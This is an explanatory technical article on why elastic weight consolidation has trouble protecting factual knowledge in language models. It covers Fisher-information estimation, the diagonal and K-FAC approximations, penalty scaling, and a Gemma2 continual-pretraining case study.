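# Why elastic weight consolidation struggles in language models: locating where factual knowledge is stored in parameters

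## What elastic weight consolidation does and what it needs to know

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) is a method for training a neural network on new data while keeping what the network learned from old data. A neural network computes its output using a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights to lower the loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are. EWC adds a term to the loss that pulls each weight towards its old value, and pulls harder on the weights that mattered more for the old data. Researchers at DeepMind introduced the method in 2016 and tested it on images of digits and on video games. Others later applied it to language models, which are networks that predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) of a text.

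A language model trained on enough text can complete many statements of fact. Here, a fact is a subject, a relation and an object, such as "the Space Needle, is in the city of, Seattle", where the model can supply the object when given the subject and the relation. Suppose a model completes this one correctly, and its developers then train it on recent news reports. This training aims only to lower the loss on those reports. It can change any weight, including those the model relied on to produce "Seattle", and it doesn't measure whether the model can still complete the fact.

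When a neural network is trained on new data, its performance on what it learned earlier can drop sharply, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network on 17 addition problems involving the number one until it answered all of them, and then on 17 problems involving the number two. After one round on the twos, the network no longer answered the ones problems properly. Performance dropped at first even on 1 + 2 and 2 + 1, which were in both sets.

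The most direct remedy is replay, which means training on stored or generated examples of earlier data together with the new data. In *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) objected that the store of examples must grow in proportion to the number of tasks. Their alternative, EWC, keeps no examples, only the old value of each weight and a number for that weight's importance.

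### From Bayes' rule to a penalty

The derivation starts from a learner that nobody can build. Write θ for the full list of weights, D_old for the old data and D_new for the new data. An ideal Bayesian learner would hold a probability distribution over all possible settings of θ instead of one setting. After the old data that distribution is the posterior p(θ | D_old). When new data arrive, the old posterior serves as the new prior, and Bayes' rule gives

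log p(θ | D_old, D_new) = log p(D_new | θ) + log p(θ | D_old) − log p(D_new | D_old)

The last term does not contain θ, so training can ignore it. The term log p(D_new | θ) is the negative of the ordinary loss on the new data. Everything the old data contribute is in log p(θ | D_old), so a learner that kept this term exactly would not need to see the old data again.

For a real network the term is out of reach, and EWC puts a much simpler expression in its place. Huszár (2017), in *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation*, sets out the steps more fully than the original paper. Let θ∗ be the weights at the end of training on the old data, and assume that they sit at a minimum of −log p(θ | D_old). The slope at a minimum is zero, so the first term of interest in a Taylor expansion is the quadratic one:

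−log p(θ | D_old) ≈ ½ (θ − θ∗)ᵀ H (θ − θ∗) + constant

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. It describes the loss curvature, which is how fast the loss rises when the weights move in a given direction from the trained model. This step, called the Laplace approximation, treats the posterior as a Gaussian centred on θ∗, narrow in directions where the loss rises steeply and wide where it hardly rises.

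The Hessian of a large network requires a lot of computation, so EWC replaces it with N·F, where N is the number of old examples and F is the Fisher information. F measures how strongly the model's output probabilities respond to small changes in its weights. Huszár notes that this replacement assumes near-perfect predictions on the old data. Kirkpatrick and colleagues point out that F is practical because it requires only first derivatives, which training computes anyway, and because it is never negative in any direction, so moving the weights away from their old values never lowers the penalty.

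Even F is too big to store, because it has one entry for every pair of weights, or 10¹⁸ entries for a model with a billion weights. EWC keeps only the billion entries on the diagonal, one per weight, and sets the rest to zero. This diagonal approximation discards every term that describes how weights act together, so it can't represent cases where changing one weight does no harm as long as another changes with it.

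Finally, an adjustable strength λ takes the place of the sample size N. The loss that EWC minimises is then

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ∗)²

L_new(θ) is the loss on the new data alone. The index i runs over all the weights, θᵢ is the current value of weight i, and θᵢ∗ is its value at the end of training on the old data. Fᵢ is the diagonal Fisher entry for that weight and serves as the measure of its importance. The developer chooses λ. Setting it to zero gives ordinary training, while a very large value keeps every weight with a non-zero Fᵢ very close to θᵢ∗.

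*On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (van de Ven, 2025) explains that Fᵢ is an average of squared derivatives. Each derivative is that of an answer's log probability with respect to weight i, computed at the old weights. The average covers inputs from the old data and, for each input, answers drawn from the model's own output probabilities. Much of the existing code takes shortcuts in computing this average, which the next section discusses.

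*Enabling Continual Learning in Neural Networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017), DeepMind's plain-language account of the method, compares the penalty to a set of springs, one on each connection, with stiffness proportional to the connection's importance, hence the name "elastic". The method also assumes that large networks have many weight settings that perform equally well, so a good solution for the new data probably exists close to the old weights. The penalty keeps the search near those weights.

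For a third batch of data, Kirkpatrick and colleagues suggested holding the weights near the solutions for both earlier batches. Huszár showed that using separate penalties counts the oldest data twice, because training on the second batch already held the weights near the solution for the first. His correction is a single penalty centred on the most recent weights, with the importance values from all earlier batches added together. Storage then stays constant however many batches arrive, but each weight's single importance value must summarise a growing number of batches.

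### An example with two weights

A network with two weights is enough to show how much depends on the Fᵢ. Both weights have the old value 0, and for each of them the new-task loss is ½(θ − 1)², so the new task would like both to move to 1. Under EWC each weight minimises

½(θ − 1)² + ½ λF θ²

Setting the derivative to zero gives (θ − 1) + λFθ = 0, so θ = 1/(1 + λF). A weight with λF = 9 moves only to 0.1, while one with λF = 0.1 moves to 0.91, nearly all the way to 1.

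Now let λ = 1 and suppose the importance values are exactly right, so that the old loss rises by ½(9θ₁² + 0.1θ₂²) as the weights move away from 0. The table compares the outcome with three alternatives: no penalty, a penalty of the same average strength applied equally to both weights, and EWC with the two importance values swapped.

| Penalty | Weight 1 ends at | Weight 2 ends at | Rise in old loss | New loss remaining |
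|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.55 | 0.00 |
| Equal (λF = 4.55 for both) | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.67 |
| EWC, correct values | 0.10 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.41 |
| EWC, swapped values | 0.91 | 0.10 | 3.72 | 0.41 |

Swapping the importance values leaves performance on the new task unchanged but makes the damage to the old task about 43 times larger. The old task is then damaged almost as much as with no penalty, even though the penalty still reduces performance on the new task. A penalty that weights all parameters equally does far better than one with misplaced importance values. EWC is therefore worth using only if the importance values are at least roughly in the right places, and the loss on the new data doesn't show whether they are.

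*Synaptic metaplasticity in binarized neural networks* applies the same test to a whole network in a control experiment that computes EWC's importance values and then shuffles them at random among the weights. This separates the benefit of knowing which weights matter from the benefit of simply limiting how much weights change.

### The first experiments

Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2017) began with MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They made each new task by rearranging the pixels of every image in the same random way, so each task was as hard as the original but needed a different solution. A network with two hidden layers of 400 units learned three such tasks in turn, without revisiting earlier data. With plain training, the network forgot the first task as it learned the second. An equal penalty on all weights preserved much of the first task but left too little freedom to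 learn the second, much as in the table. With EWC, the network did well on both.

They also compared the Fisher values of pairs of tasks, layer by layer, to see whether the tasks used separate weights. Two tasks that differed only in a small square of pixels depended on similar weights throughout the network. When nearly the whole image was rearranged, the tasks overlapped little in the early layers but still overlapped considerably in the layers near the output.

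The second test used Atari video games. An agent played ten games in a random order, with returns to earlier ones. Its score on each game was capped at 1, roughly human level, for a maximum total of 10. Without EWC the total stayed below 1, so the agent never retained more than about one game. With EWC it learned several, though it did not match the scores of ten separately trained networks. Besides EWC, the agent used a module that recognised the current game, a separate short-term replay store for each game, and a small number of weights reserved for each game.

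Kirkpatrick and colleagues also tested the importance values by training an agent on a single game and then adding random noise to its weights. Noise that spared the weights with high Fisher values did less harm than noise spread evenly, so the values were informative. But noise confined to directions that should have had no effect, according to the Fisher estimate, did as much harm as the noise that spared the high-Fisher weights. The estimate had underestimated how much some weights mattered, and Kirkpatrick and colleagues thought this was probably the chief limitation of their implementation.

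Later work has confirmed the basic result on small image problems. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), in a replication also titled *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, found that EWC caused much less forgetting than plain training on rearranged and rotated digits, but slightly impaired the learning of new tasks. Van de Ven tested EWC on digits and on CIFAR-10, a harder collection of small colour photographs, splitting the ten classes in each into five tasks of two. Average accuracy at the end of the sequence rose from 85.4 per cent without a penalty to about 99 per cent with EWC on the digits, and from 69.5 per cent to between 83 and 85 per cent on CIFAR-10.

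These successes involve a handful of tasks with clear boundaries. Each task has many examples that exercise the same skill, and in van de Ven's tests each has its own output layer. By contrast, a language model may hold many thousands of facts with no boundaries between them, and a given fact may occur in only a few of the old examples. All the facts also share the same output vocabulary. In the overlap measurements on digits, similar tasks shared weights at every depth. This suggests that facts phrased in the same language would also share weights heavily, though the digit experiments cannot establish that.

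Zenke, Poole and Ganguli (2017), in *Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence*, point out that a task which constrains only a few directions in weight space leaves the others free for later tasks. If each of many thousands of facts adds its own constraints, a penalty that protects them all might leave little freedom to learn anything new. How much freedom remains is an empirical question, since facts that share structure may also share constraints.

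### Two related methods

Zenke and colleagues made their remark when they proposed synaptic intelligence (SI), a penalty of the same form as EWC with a different measure of importance. At every training step, SI multiplies each weight's change by the slope of the loss and uses the result to update a running total of how much that weight has reduced the loss. When the task ends, it divides the total by the square of the weight's net change over the task, plus a small constant to prevent division by zero. SI therefore measures importance throughout training, whereas EWC measures it only at the final weights. On a quadratic loss in which the weights do not interact, SI recovers the diagonal of the Hessian, which EWC's Fisher values approximate.

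LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021), restricts how the weights can change. It freezes a weight matrix W₀ and adds to it a trainable product BA of two much smaller matrices. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a product of rank 8, training adjusts about 65,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. LoRA was designed to reduce the compute and memory needed for fine-tuning, and it does not estimate which weights matter for the old data. The model's old answers can still change, because the layer now computes W₀x + BAx for every input x.

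### How a transformer recalls a fact

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each input token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention, which moves information between token positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron, also called a feed-forward layer), which processes each position separately. For example, attention can move information from the vector at "Needle" to the vector at "of". Both components add their results to the existing vector at each position, and the model predicts the next token from the final vector at the last position.

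MLP layers hold about two-thirds of a transformer's weights, and researchers often describe them as a store of keys and values. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, write the layer as

MLP(x) = f(x·Kᵀ)·V

Each row of the matrix K is a key, and each row of V is the corresponding value. The layer compares the incoming vector x with every key, the function f turns the matches into coefficients, and the output is the sum of the values weighted by those coefficients. Recent work such as *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) interprets the formula the same way.

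Measurements in the 2020 paper suggest that facts are not stored one per slot. In a 16-layer model with 4,096 keys per layer, a typical input activated between 10 and 50 per cent of the keys in a layer. In at least 68 per cent of cases, the layer's top prediction differed from the top prediction of every individual value in it, so the layer's prediction was a blend. Each key also tended to respond to several patterns. Annotators who looked at the inputs that most activated a given key found an average of 3.6 distinct patterns per key.

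In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023), Geva, Bastings and colleagues traced how GPT-2 (1.5 billion weights) and GPT-J (6 billion) recall facts, using about 1,200 facts for each model. For example, the models complete "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". Early MLP layers add many attributes of Beats Music to the vector at the subject's last token. Information about the relation, ownership, then reaches the last position in the prompt. In the upper layers, attention extracts the matching attribute from the subject's vector. Blocking attention from the last position to the subject in the middle and upper layers reduced the probability of the right answer by up to 60 per cent.

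This pattern of extraction appeared in about 70 per cent of predictions, so it is common but not universal. Where it holds, a single fact depends on both MLP weights in the lower layers and attention weights in the upper layers, and damage to either may be enough to lose the answer.

### Three meanings of "where a fact is stored"

Localisation is any method that assigns a fact to particular layers, neurons, weights or directions. In work on localisation, the phrase "where a fact is stored" has three meanings.

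- **Weights whose change harms the answer.** Disturb them, and "Seattle" loses probability.
- **Internal states that carry the answer.** These are the vectors, at some token and some layer, that contain what the model needs to produce "Seattle" on a given run. Causal tracing looks for them by corrupting the subject and restoring one state at a time.
- **Weights that can be edited to change the answer.** Knowledge editing changes a model's weights so that it completes the sentence with, say, "Rome", while other answers stay as they were.

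These senses are easy to confuse, and evidence about one does not always apply to another. A state depends on weights, often very many. For example, the vector at the last token of "Space Needle" after ten layers depends on attention and MLP weights in all ten, so finding that state does not show which of those weights need protection. In their 2023 paper, Geva and colleagues make a related distinction between where critical information is held during a run and where it moves from one position to another.

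To protect a fact, EWC has to identify every place where a change would spoil the answer, whereas editing the fact requires only one place where a change is enough to alter the answer. An edit to one MLP layer can therefore succeed even if the fact depends on dozens of others.

EWC only needs to identify the weights whose change harms the answer. The penalty works the same way whether a high Fᵢ came from a fact about the Space Needle, one about Beats Music, or both, so EWC doesn't need a map of where each fact is stored. It may therefore still work even if causal tracing fails to locate a fact or an edit works in an unexpected layer.

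Elastic weight consolidation still relies heavily on one number per weight. Fᵢ must be high for every weight whose change would damage any of many thousands of old facts, including those that rarely appear in the old data, and low for enough other weights that the model can keep learning. A per-weight sensitivity score was good enough to be useful on digits and video games, but it may not be good enough for facts.

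## How importance is estimated, and which facts the estimate misses

To compute the importance values for a language model, a developer picks n texts or questions that stand for the old data and takes the trained model's gradient on each, which lists the derivatives for all the weights. The average of the squares is then

Fᵢ ≈ (1/n) Σₖ gₖᵢ²

where gₖᵢ is the derivative of the answer's log probability on example k with respect to weight i. The result depends on which answer the developer scores and which examples the sample contains. Simple arithmetic shows how large the resulting errors can be for facts.

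### Which answer to score

The true Fisher averages over answers drawn from the model's own probabilities, while the empirical Fisher uses only the gradient of the recorded answer. The empirical Fisher needs no sampling, and a lot of EWC code uses it.

The two differ most for facts that the model knows well. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model gives the right one probability p. The model computes p from a number z, the logit, as p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The derivative of the log probability with respect to z is 1 − p for the right answer and −p for the wrong one. The empirical Fisher for the logit is therefore (1 − p)². The true Fisher weights both squares by the probability of each answer:

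p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

| Probability of the right answer | Empirical Fisher | True Fisher | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 9 |
| 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 99 |
| 0.999 | 0.000001 | 0.000999 | 999 |

When a model assigns a fact a probability of 0.99, the fact's estimated importance is 99 times lower under the empirical Fisher than under the true Fisher. By the chain rule, the same factor applies to every weight that influences the logit.

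The true Fisher also shrinks as the model becomes more confident. This is correct for small changes, because the loss is nearly flat around a confident answer, but it makes the penalty too low for larger ones. Lowering p from 0.99 to 0.5, for example, requires a logit change of 4.6 and raises the loss on that question by 0.68. With λ = 1, the quadratic penalty for this change is 0.10 under the true Fisher and 0.001 under the empirical Fisher. The empirical Fisher's penalty is too low by a factor of about 650.

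Questions that the model gets wrong dominate the empirical Fisher. If the model gives the recorded answer a probability of 0.99 on 999 questions and 0.01 on one, the 999 contribute 0.10 in total and the one contributes 0.98, or about 91 per cent of the sum. In *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning*, Wiest (2026) measured this effect in a small two-class network after flipping 5 per cent of its training labels. The flipped examples accounted for 78 per cent of the total importance. If the old data for a language model contain errors, or statements that the model never learned, most of EWC's protection may go to them.

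Liu and Chang (2026), in *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, blame the same weakness for much of EWC's poor performance on image tasks. They reverse the sign of every logit when computing the importance values, so that a confidently right answer looks confidently wrong and produces a large gradient. In their most favourable image test, this raised final accuracy from 5.8 to 58.9 per cent. They also trained a vision-language model on four tasks in turn. Its accuracy on the first task, answering questions about images, fell from about 68 per cent to 18.7 per cent with ordinary EWC and to 33.6 per cent with reversed logits. The reversed values no longer approximate the loss curvature, so the Bayesian derivation of EWC doesn't support them, and the case for the method rests on these results.

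Wiest's remedy is to divide each example's squared gradient by the squared size of the gradient at the model's output. This removes most of the extra influence that badly predicted examples have on the importance estimate. On ImageNet-R, a set of images in varied artistic styles, it raised accuracy by 2.0 percentage points over EWC in a test with settings fixed in advance. The same test on Qwen2.5-3B, a language model with about 3 billion weights, found no clear difference. In an earlier comparison on that model, ordinary EWC and Liu and Chang's version both scored 0.597, against 0.576 without a penalty. These language tests covered skills such as classifying opinions and answering science questions, so they don't show whether better weighting would preserve individual facts. They also provide no evidence that it fixes EWC in language models generally.

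Van de Ven compared five ways of computing the Fisher, using the same image tasks as before. On CIFAR-10 the best accuracy for each was:

| How the Fisher was computed | Final accuracy (%) | Training time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Every possible answer, all examples | 84.9 | 972 |
| Every possible answer, 500 examples | 84.6 | 668 |
| One answer sampled from the model | 83.8 | 817 |
| Recorded answer (empirical Fisher) | 83.3 | 817 |
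| Recorded answers, squared after combining a batch of 128 | 83.4 | 667 |

He recommends reducing the number of examples before making any other approximation. That advice is hard to follow in a language model, because scoring every possible answer requires a separate gradient for each token in the vocabulary, which often has more than 100,000 tokens. Sampling an answer from the model takes much less computation and still estimates the true Fisher information without bias.

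The batched shortcut, which van de Ven thinks is probably the most common, averages the gradients of many examples before squaring. If the derivatives for two facts with respect to a weight are 1 and −1, the average of the squares is 1, but the square of the average is 0. On the digits task, the batched version reached the same accuracy as the exact one but needed a λ orders of magnitude larger. A λ copied from another paper can therefore make EWC look useless only because the two implementations compute the Fisher differently.

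### Which examples to include

The importance values should represent everything the model learned from its old data, but the people who adapt a language model often don't have those data, because developers frequently release trained models without them (Li, Dangel and colleagues, 2025, *Fishers for Free?*). They have to use a substitute set. The researchers who trained Google's Gemma2 on Lithuanian text, for instance, used a benchmark of questions.

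For a single skill, a small sample seems enough. Van de Ven's 500 images gave nearly the same accuracy as the full set. *Affect and Effect* (2026), a study of emotion classification from brain recordings, found that the empirical Fisher needed at least about 500 samples to come close to the true Fisher. These results apply when many examples use the same weights, so one example can substitute for another.

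Facts are less interchangeable. If one question in a sample of 1,000 concerns the Space Needle, that fact contributes a thousandth of its squared gradient to Fᵢ, the importance estimate for each weight. The sample can cover at most 1,000 facts, so it misses at least 99 per cent of those in a model that holds 100,000. EWC protects a missing fact only to the extent that it depends on weights the sampled facts also use.

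How much this matters depends on how facts share weights. The weights that move information about a subject to the end of a prompt probably serve many facts, so a broad sample would assign them high importance. Weights that mainly distinguish the Space Needle from other towers would get low importance unless the sample happened to include text that uses them. The penalty may therefore preserve the model's general ability to complete factual sentences while letting particular answers change.

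Long texts further dilute a fact's contribution to the estimate. *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization* (2026), which trains a model on a long series of fact sets, estimates the Fisher from the first sequences in each set and computes one loss per sequence. The gradients at all token positions are therefore combined before squaring. In a 100-token passage, only one of those gradients may come from the token that completes a fact, and the others can partly cancel it.

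A language model can also generate the sample. *Off-Policy Merging Beats On-Policy Self-Distillation for Continual Learning* (2026) estimates a Fisher matrix from 1,858 texts that Qwen3-1.7B wrote in response to mathematics problems. This method needs no recorded answers, but the prompts still determine which facts the sample covers. Mathematics problems reveal little about which weights the model needs to recall where the Space Needle is.

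Wiest tested a variant that gives extra weight to examples whose gradients point in directions that earlier examples did not cover. This should help with unusual facts that appear in the sample, but no weighting can recover facts that are missing from it. The variant scored 0.627 on the language tasks, against 0.597 for ordinary EWC, though the comparison used the best configuration of each method, which may overstate the variant's advantage.

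### What the diagonal leaves out

Even with perfect labels and complete data, the diagonal approximation ignores interactions between weights. For a change δ in the weights, with λ = 1, the penalty is ½δᵀFδ under the full Fisher but ½ΣFᵢδᵢ² under the diagonal approximation.

Consider two weights that affect the output only through their sum, with a derivative of 1 each:

F = [[1, 1], [1, 1]]

The full charge is then ½(δ₁ + δ₂)², and the diagonal charge is ½(δ₁² + δ₂²).

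| Change in the two weights | Full charge | Diagonal charge |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (1, −1) | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1 |

The diagonal approximation gives the correct penalty when only one weight changes. But it penalizes the change (1, −1), which is harmless because it leaves the sum of the two weights unchanged, and it gives (1, 1) only half the penalty it should.

The same comparison extends to a fact that depends on many weights. The derivation below follows from the definitions alone and does not rest on a published result. Suppose the sample contains a single fact with gradient g, so that F = ggᵀ, and the weights move along that gradient by δ = tg. The two charges are

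full: ½t²(Σgᵢ²)²

diagonal: ½t²Σgᵢ⁴

so the diagonal undercharges by the factor

(Σgᵢ²)² / Σgᵢ⁴

This ratio is the effective number of weights that share the fact. If only one weight has a nonzero gradient, the ratio is 1 and the diagonal is exact. If n weights have equal gradients and the rest have none, the ratio is n. For a fact spread evenly over 10,000 weights, the penalty for a move along the gradient is one ten-thousandth of what it should be.

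The diagonal penalty underestimates the harm only when the weights move in a coordinated way. If the changes are random and independent, the penalty is right on average, because the joint terms cancel. But training produces coordinated changes. Learning that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris may make "Paris" more likely after similar prompts and "Seattle" less likely, which moves many weights at once along the old fact's gradient, in the harmful direction.

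Averaging over many examples makes the error smaller. Suppose there are N examples, and each example's gradient has the same magnitude on all d weights but random signs. For a move along one of these gradients, the full Fisher penalty is expected to be 1 + (d − 1)/N times the diagonal penalty that EWC uses. With a million weights and 1,000 examples, this ratio is still about 1,000. Gradients for real facts won't be random, so the formula only illustrates how the error scales.

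The diagonal also differs greatly from the full Fisher in networks small enough for the full matrix to be computed. *Continual Learning through Control Minimization* (2026) reports a similarity of about 0.09 between the two, where 1 means they are identical up to scale. Giving every weight equal importance scored about 0.01. EWC still reduced forgetting compared with plain training, so the diagonal can be useful even when it misses most of the matrix. A penalty with the full Fisher reduced forgetting further.

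Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models*, found a case close to the single-gradient derivation. Diffusion models generate images by removing noise step by step. In a small one trained on digits, the gradients of 1,024 examples pointed almost the same way at the noisier steps. The diagonal approximation had a relative error near 1.0 at every step they tested, about the same as replacing the whole matrix with zeros. They replaced the diagonal with a penalty along the average gradient, which takes about as much computation, and found less forgetting. A penalty along a single direction could not do the same for thousands of facts unless their gradients were also nearly parallel.

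Raising λ can compensate for a penalty that is too small, but it also increases the penalty on harmless changes. In the two-weight example, doubling λ raises the penalty for (1, 1) to the correct 2, but it also raises the penalty for the harmless (1, −1) from 1 to 2. In a language model, the same λ also applies to facts spread over very different numbers of weights. If one fact is spread over 10,000 weights and another over 10, multiplying λ by 10,000 corrects the penalty for the first but makes the penalty for the second 1,000 times too large. A larger λ also restricts weights that were free to learn. In the previous section's example, the weight with λF = 0.1 moved 0.91 of the way to its new target. With λ a hundred times larger, it would move only 0.09 of the way.

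### Keeping some of the joint terms

Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC), which James Martens and Roger Grosse introduced in 2015, keeps an estimate of how weights within a layer act together. For a layer with weight matrix W, let x be the input vector at one token position and let s be the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. The gradient for the matrix is sxᵀ, so the derivative for a given weight is one entry of s times one entry of x. As *Unifying Detection and Adaptation in Task-Free Continual Learning* (2026) sets out, K-FAC averages the two parts separately:

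A = average of xxᵀ

G = average of ssᵀ

F_W ≈ G ⊗ A

The Kronecker product, ⊗, multiplies every entry of G by every entry of A, so the estimated joint term for any two weights in the layer is one entry of G times one entry of A. For a 4,096 × 4,096 layer, the full Fisher has about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ entries. K-FAC stores two matrices with about 33.6 million entries in total, twice as many as the diagonal.

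For one example at one token position, the product equals the layer's Fisher exactly, so it no longer underestimates the penalty for changes within that layer. With several facts, K-FAC assumes that inputs and output gradients vary independently and averages them separately. This pairs the input from one fact with the output gradient from another, so the estimate distinguishes less clearly between facts. A variant called EK-FAC partly corrects for the independence assumption by re-estimating the sizes of the terms with one more pass over the data, as *Under the Influence* (2026) describes for language models.

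K-FAC normally drops all terms that link one layer to another. This matters for factual recall because recall can depend on both MLP layers low in the network and attention layers higher up. *Off-Policy Merging Beats On-Policy Self-Distillation for Continual Learning* acknowledges this omission but still describes K-FAC as significantly better than the diagonal approximation.

Some evidence suggests that the joint terms help EWC on language. *Does Financial Speech Need Continual Learning Regularization?* (2026) cites a 2021 experiment by McInerney and colleagues in which BERT, an early pretrained language model, matched medical terms in a text to database entries. EWC reduced forgetting by 51 per cent with K-FAC and by 27 per cent with the diagonal. If that result carries over to facts in larger models, part of EWC's trouble comes from the diagonal approximation rather than from a limit on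 what a quadratic penalty can protect.

### Why the penalty fades in large pretrained models

The values of Fᵢ in a pretrained language model can be so small that EWC has no visible effect. Kruengkrai and Yamagishi (*Mitigating the Diminishing Effect of Elastic Weight Consolidation*, 2022) trained BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using the MNLI dataset, and then whether evidence supports a claim, using FEVER. They estimated importance from 1 per cent of the MNLI examples, and varying the sample from 0.1 to 10 per cent made no significant difference.

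EWC did nothing to prevent forgetting when the penalty weight λ was between 1 and 10,000. It began to help at 100,000 and worked best at 10 million. Kruengkrai and Yamagishi traced this to the fact that EWC squares gradients to estimate importance. Most gradients are small after training has converged, and their squares are far smaller. Of the non-zero importance values, 85.9 per cent were below 10⁻¹⁰. The standard 16-bit half-precision format would round such values to zero.

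Two proposed changes would bring the penalty back to a normal scale. One takes the square root of the whole sum in the penalty. The other uses absolute values instead of squares for both the gradient and the change in each weight. The table shows accuracy after training on both datasets, with the best λ for each method.

| Method | λ | MNLI, old (%) | FEVER, new (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | none | 74.9 | 88.2 |
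| EWC with equal importance for all weights | 0.01 | 75.9 | 88.0 |
| EWC | 10,000,000 | 79.3 | 86.3 |
| Square root of the penalty | 1,000 | 78.7 | 86.8 |
| Absolute values | 1 | 78.7 | 87.2 |
| Both datasets mixed together | none | 83.9 | 87.8 |

Accuracy on MNLI was 83.9 per cent before the model was trained on FEVER. Plain training on FEVER lowered it by 9.0 points. EWC recovered 4.4 of those points but did somewhat worse on FEVER, while giving every weight equal importance recovered only 1.0. The Fisher values therefore helped identify which weights mattered, even though the values were tiny. The rescaled versions did about as well as EWC, so their main benefit was a more convenient λ.

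Results on other pairs of datasets were weaker. When the model was trained on MNLI and then on VitaminC, a harder fact-checking set, EWC raised final MNLI accuracy only from 76.0 to 76.5 per cent. Mixing the datasets during training gave 84.0 per cent.

If every importance value is too small by the same factor, a larger λ corrects the problem completely. The fading that Kruengkrai and Yamagishi found is therefore a different problem from misjudging which weights matter. Because of this fading, a failed test of EWC is weak evidence unless the researchers searched a wide enough range of λ. *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization* addresses a related problem of scale. It rescales each new Fisher estimate to the average size of the first, so that no set of facts counts for more just because its raw gradients were larger.

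In the two-way question, an answer with probability 0.5 is 2,500 times as important as one with probability 0.99 under the empirical Fisher, but only 50 times as important when absolute gradients are used. The absolute-value version therefore gives confidently known facts more relative protection, though the experiments did not measure individual facts.

### Memory, and reusing the optimiser's records

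During training, elastic weight consolidation keeps the old weights and the importance values in memory alongside the model. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Weight Regularization for Low-Rank Continual Learning*, put the total at three times the size of the original model. For 7 billion weights at two bytes each, that is 42 gigabytes instead of 14, not counting the gradients and other numbers that training needs.

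Applying EWC to LoRA reduces the resources EWC needs. One approach gives separate importance values to the entries of LoRA's two small matrices, but the effect of an entry in one matrix depends on the entries in the other. Zheng and colleagues therefore compute importance for the full change that the two matrices produce together. On a sequence of image tasks, final accuracy was 83.0 per cent without a penalty, 86.4 with separate values and 87.9 with their method. Fixed importance values, computed once on the pretrained model, gave only 83.9.

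Computing the Fisher also takes time. Adam, the most common optimiser for neural networks, already keeps a running average of each weight's squared gradient during training, which it uses to set the size of that weight's updates. Li and colleagues propose using this average in place of the Fisher diagonal. In their EWC experiments, computing the Fisher took about 1,250 seconds, while loading and rescaling Adam's values took less than one second.

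On CIFAR-100, split into ten tasks, accuracy was 75.3 per cent with Adam's values and 76.0 per cent with the Fisher. Without the rescaling, accuracy with Adam's values fell to 61.5 per cent. These networks had at most about 2 million weights and processed only images. Li and colleagues also tested language models, but for other purposes, such as merging several trained models into one. Adam's values worked about as well as the Fisher in those tests too.

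Adam computed its averages from the original training data, so this approach does not require access to that data, but developers rarely release the averages. The averages also have the same flaw as the batched Fisher, since Adam combines the gradients of a whole batch before squaring, and they give more weight to recent data. With the common decay rate of 0.999, a squared gradient from 5,000 steps before the end of training has less than 1 per cent of the weight of one from the last step. A fact that appeared only early in training would contribute almost nothing to these averages, even if the model could still recall it.

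## Gemma2 trained on Lithuanian: a case where the penalty helps

Despite these flaws in the importance values, EWC can reduce forgetting in a language model with billions of weights. In *Full-Parameter Continual Pretraining of Gemma2*, Šliogeris, Daniušis and Nakvosas (2025) took the 2-billion-weight version of Gemma2, which Google had already trained to follow instructions, and trained all its weights further on Lithuanian text. They used 10 per cent of the Lithuanian part of CulturaX, a multilingual collection of web pages.

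They did not have Google's original training data, so they used the empirical Fisher to compute the importance values from MMLU, a set of about 16,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. They trained one model at each of six penalty strengths (λ = 0, 10², 10³, 10⁶, 10⁹ and 10¹²). They tested the models on seven benchmarks, each in English and Lithuanian, which covered school science, reading comprehension, mathematics word problems, common sense (two benchmarks), common misconceptions, and MMLU itself.

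Without the penalty, accuracy fell considerably. Šliogeris and colleagues suggest that ordinary web pages could add little to a model whose earlier training data were larger and more varied. With the penalty, the model forgot less English on all seven benchmarks. The penalty also improved the Lithuanian results on five of the seven, all except reading comprehension and misconceptions.

The best strength depended on the skill. CulturaX contains little mathematics, and the model kept its ability to solve word problems only when λ was above about 10⁶. With λ = 10¹², the model scored almost the same as the original Gemma2, so it had learned almost nothing. Its answers were fluent, as scored by a separate Lithuanian language model, for λ below 10⁹ and became less so as λ rose further. These thresholds are rough because the strengths tested above 10³ were a thousand times apart, but the need for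 large values fits what Kruengkrai and Yamagishi found in BERT.

### What the benchmarks measure

The experiment used MMLU both to set the penalty and to test it. EWC protected the weights that affect those questions, so the English MMLU score is weak evidence that the protection extends to anything else. Šliogeris and colleagues acknowledge the overlap and add that using MMLU to estimate the weights' importance needs a theoretical justification. The other six benchmarks don't have this overlap. The mathematics result is the most informative of them because the model has to work out a solution, while on MMLU it only has to choose an option.

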